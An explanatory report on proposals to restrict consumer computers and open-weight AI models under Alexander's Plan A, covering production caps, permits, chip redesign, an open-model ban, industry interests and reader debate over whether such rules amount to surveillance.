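Governments would limit consumer hardware if production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level. Alexander expects this to happen in the mid-2030s at present growth rates, or earlier if AI causes an economic boom. Governments could then cap production and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or combine the two by capping only the chips that manufacturers had not redesigned.

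The estimate of 5 to 10 percent applies only to training, which requires the devices to work together on one model. That is difficult over the internet. Alexander puts the largest successful decentralized training run at about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that run used AI chips.

Inference doesn't require such cooperation, because each machine can answer requests on its own. If the world has about 7 billion phones and computers, 5 to 10 percent is 350 to 700 million devices. By the earlier estimate, one organization could run about 2,000 agents using a strong open model on 10,000 large-memory Macs, which is at least 35,000 times fewer devices.

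A trigger based on total production would also give poor warning of growth in inference capacity. If Mac Studio sales rose tenfold, from 250,000 to 2.5 million a year, the extra machines would add only about 0.15 percent to the roughly 1.5 billion phones and computers made annually. The increase in total computing power would be larger, because each Mac Studio has far more than a phone, but it would still be nowhere near a doubling. Analysts concerned about inference would need to track sales of large-memory machines separately.

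### Permits and redesigned chips

Under a production cap, the government would issue a fixed number of permits, and manufacturers would need permits for every machine they sold. The permit price would rise until demand fell to the cap, and ordinary buyers would pay part of that price.

The design of the permit would determine who paid most. At $2 per gigabyte of memory, it would add $32 to the price of a 16 GB laptop and $1,024 to that of a 512 GB Mac Studio. The $1,024 is less than 5 percent of the Mac Studio's price and would probably not deter a company that earned money from running models. Permits would therefore limit the total number of machines but might shift more of them to AI users.

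Limits on consumer machines could harm the people who benefit most from cheap local hardware. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes cap-and-trade for AI to reward efficiency, partly because the need for expensive computing has marginalized academics and smaller companies. A cap that raised the price of desktop computers could marginalize them further.

Redesigning chips would avoid limits on production but be technically difficult. Keep the Future Human describes controls for the most advanced AI hardware, including chips that connect only to approved chips and chips that need a license for each set amount of training or inference. Aarne and Petrie think most of the controls they consider would be poorly suited to consumer chips. They suggest encouraging more limited devices instead, such as game consoles, which make it hard to run arbitrary software.

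Readers who commented on Alexander's essay at Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a chip can be bad at AI but good at everything else. Critics pointed out that AI and graphics both rely on linear algebra, which is mostly multiplication and addition. Defenders replied that AI chips are optimized for particular kinds of linear algebra, so a manufacturer could leave out the specialized parts.

Without its matrix-multiplication circuits, the M5 Ultra would probably process prompts at closer to the M3 Ultra's speed, about 2.5 times slower, but it would generate text almost as fast. A redesign meant to prevent training could therefore leave much of a machine's usefulness for inference intact.

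Software restrictions are easier to add than hardware ones, but also easier to remove. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that ran at roughly half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and by 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit. Any redesign would also leave existing machines unchanged, and they would become more valuable.

### Controlling models instead of machines

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would stop large companies in the United States and China from producing new open-weight models after 2030, but governments would not search for copies of older ones. The restriction on new models would address inference on consumer machines more directly than any of the plan's hardware rules.

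The effect would start small and grow. If today's lag held, a large Mac would at first run models six months to a year behind the best closed ones. After five years without new releases, it would be more than five years behind, apart from any improvements people made to the old models. A leak, or a release by a developer in a country outside the agreement, could close much of that gap at once.

Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but offers two arguments for it. First, open models may disappear anyway, because the latest cost more than $100 million to train and few companies would give away a model that cost $10 billion. Second, developers cannot enforce safeguards on a model after releasing its parameters. Alexander reports that the US government banned the closed model Claude Fable until Anthropic promised more protection against its use for hacking and terrorism. A developer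 could not add such protection to copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

To keep power from concentrating in a few companies, Plan A would make AI companies publish their research and would give more countries a share of computing power. The plan's forecast for 2035 is about ten companies in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading one. Alexander is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the ban and leave out the measures that spread power. Even if it adopted both, people could no longer get a new model that worked without sending their data to a company.

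Companies on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have a commercial stake in it. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering limits on these models, and Nvidia organized an open letter opposing such limits, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed days later, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia gains from open models because their users need hardware. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the opposite incentive for large US labs, which are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models threaten their business.

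China's position may matter more than either. Most open-weight models are Chinese, and Alexander thinks a Chinese ban on producing them would be very effective, but a US ban on serving them would not.

### Whether chip rules amount to surveillance

Alexander wrote the essay because many critics had called Plan A's chip rules Orwellian. His main reply compares them to the rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, but most people never notice.

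Alexander estimates that the rules would raise AI chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to the 95th. These percentiles are guesses. His range was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert he consulted suggested the 20th to the 95th. He adds that the US government began requiring chipmakers to verify their customers' identities in January 2026, and that hardly anyone objected.

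The comparison with controlled medicines works well for accelerators, which a few large companies buy. It is less reassuring for consumer computers. Pharmacies record each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that doctors can search, and the equivalent for Macs would be a register of individual buyers. Plan A does not propose such a register, but a strict memory threshold might require one.

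One critic among the blog's readers, who builds home computers from old server parts, also noted that powerful chips become cheap enough for home use after some years, so a fixed threshold eventually covers hobbyists' machines. The reader objected to chips that control what owners may do on their own computers, and rejected the argument that existing surveillance makes more of it acceptable. A defender answered that few people would lose anything they cared about, and that a threat to human survival should outweigh a hobby.

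Another dispute was whether the rules would keep expanding to cover more hardware. One defender argued that the law draws arbitrary lines all the time, citing the US limit on rodent hairs in apple butter. A critic replied that nobody profits from extra rodent hair, while chipmakers profit from designing the fastest chip that stays under a limit. The critic argued that regulators would then widen the rule to cover that chip, and might eventually cover nearly every computer.

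The United States has both tightened and loosened export limits on computing hardware. It revised its definition of a controlled AI chip in October 2023, and Aarne and Petrie judge the new definition a success because smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But when consumer computers reached the export threshold in 1999, the government raised it. Officials are more likely to loosen a limit if they think the newly covered machines are harmless, and they may not think that of computers that can run strong AI models.

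The reader with the home-built computer proposed instead that governments should never restrict anything that can run on a normal 120-volt outlet. One outlet can power four M5 Ultras, which is enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government that accepted this boundary could not use hardware rules to keep people from running such models at home, and would have to rely on controlling the models.
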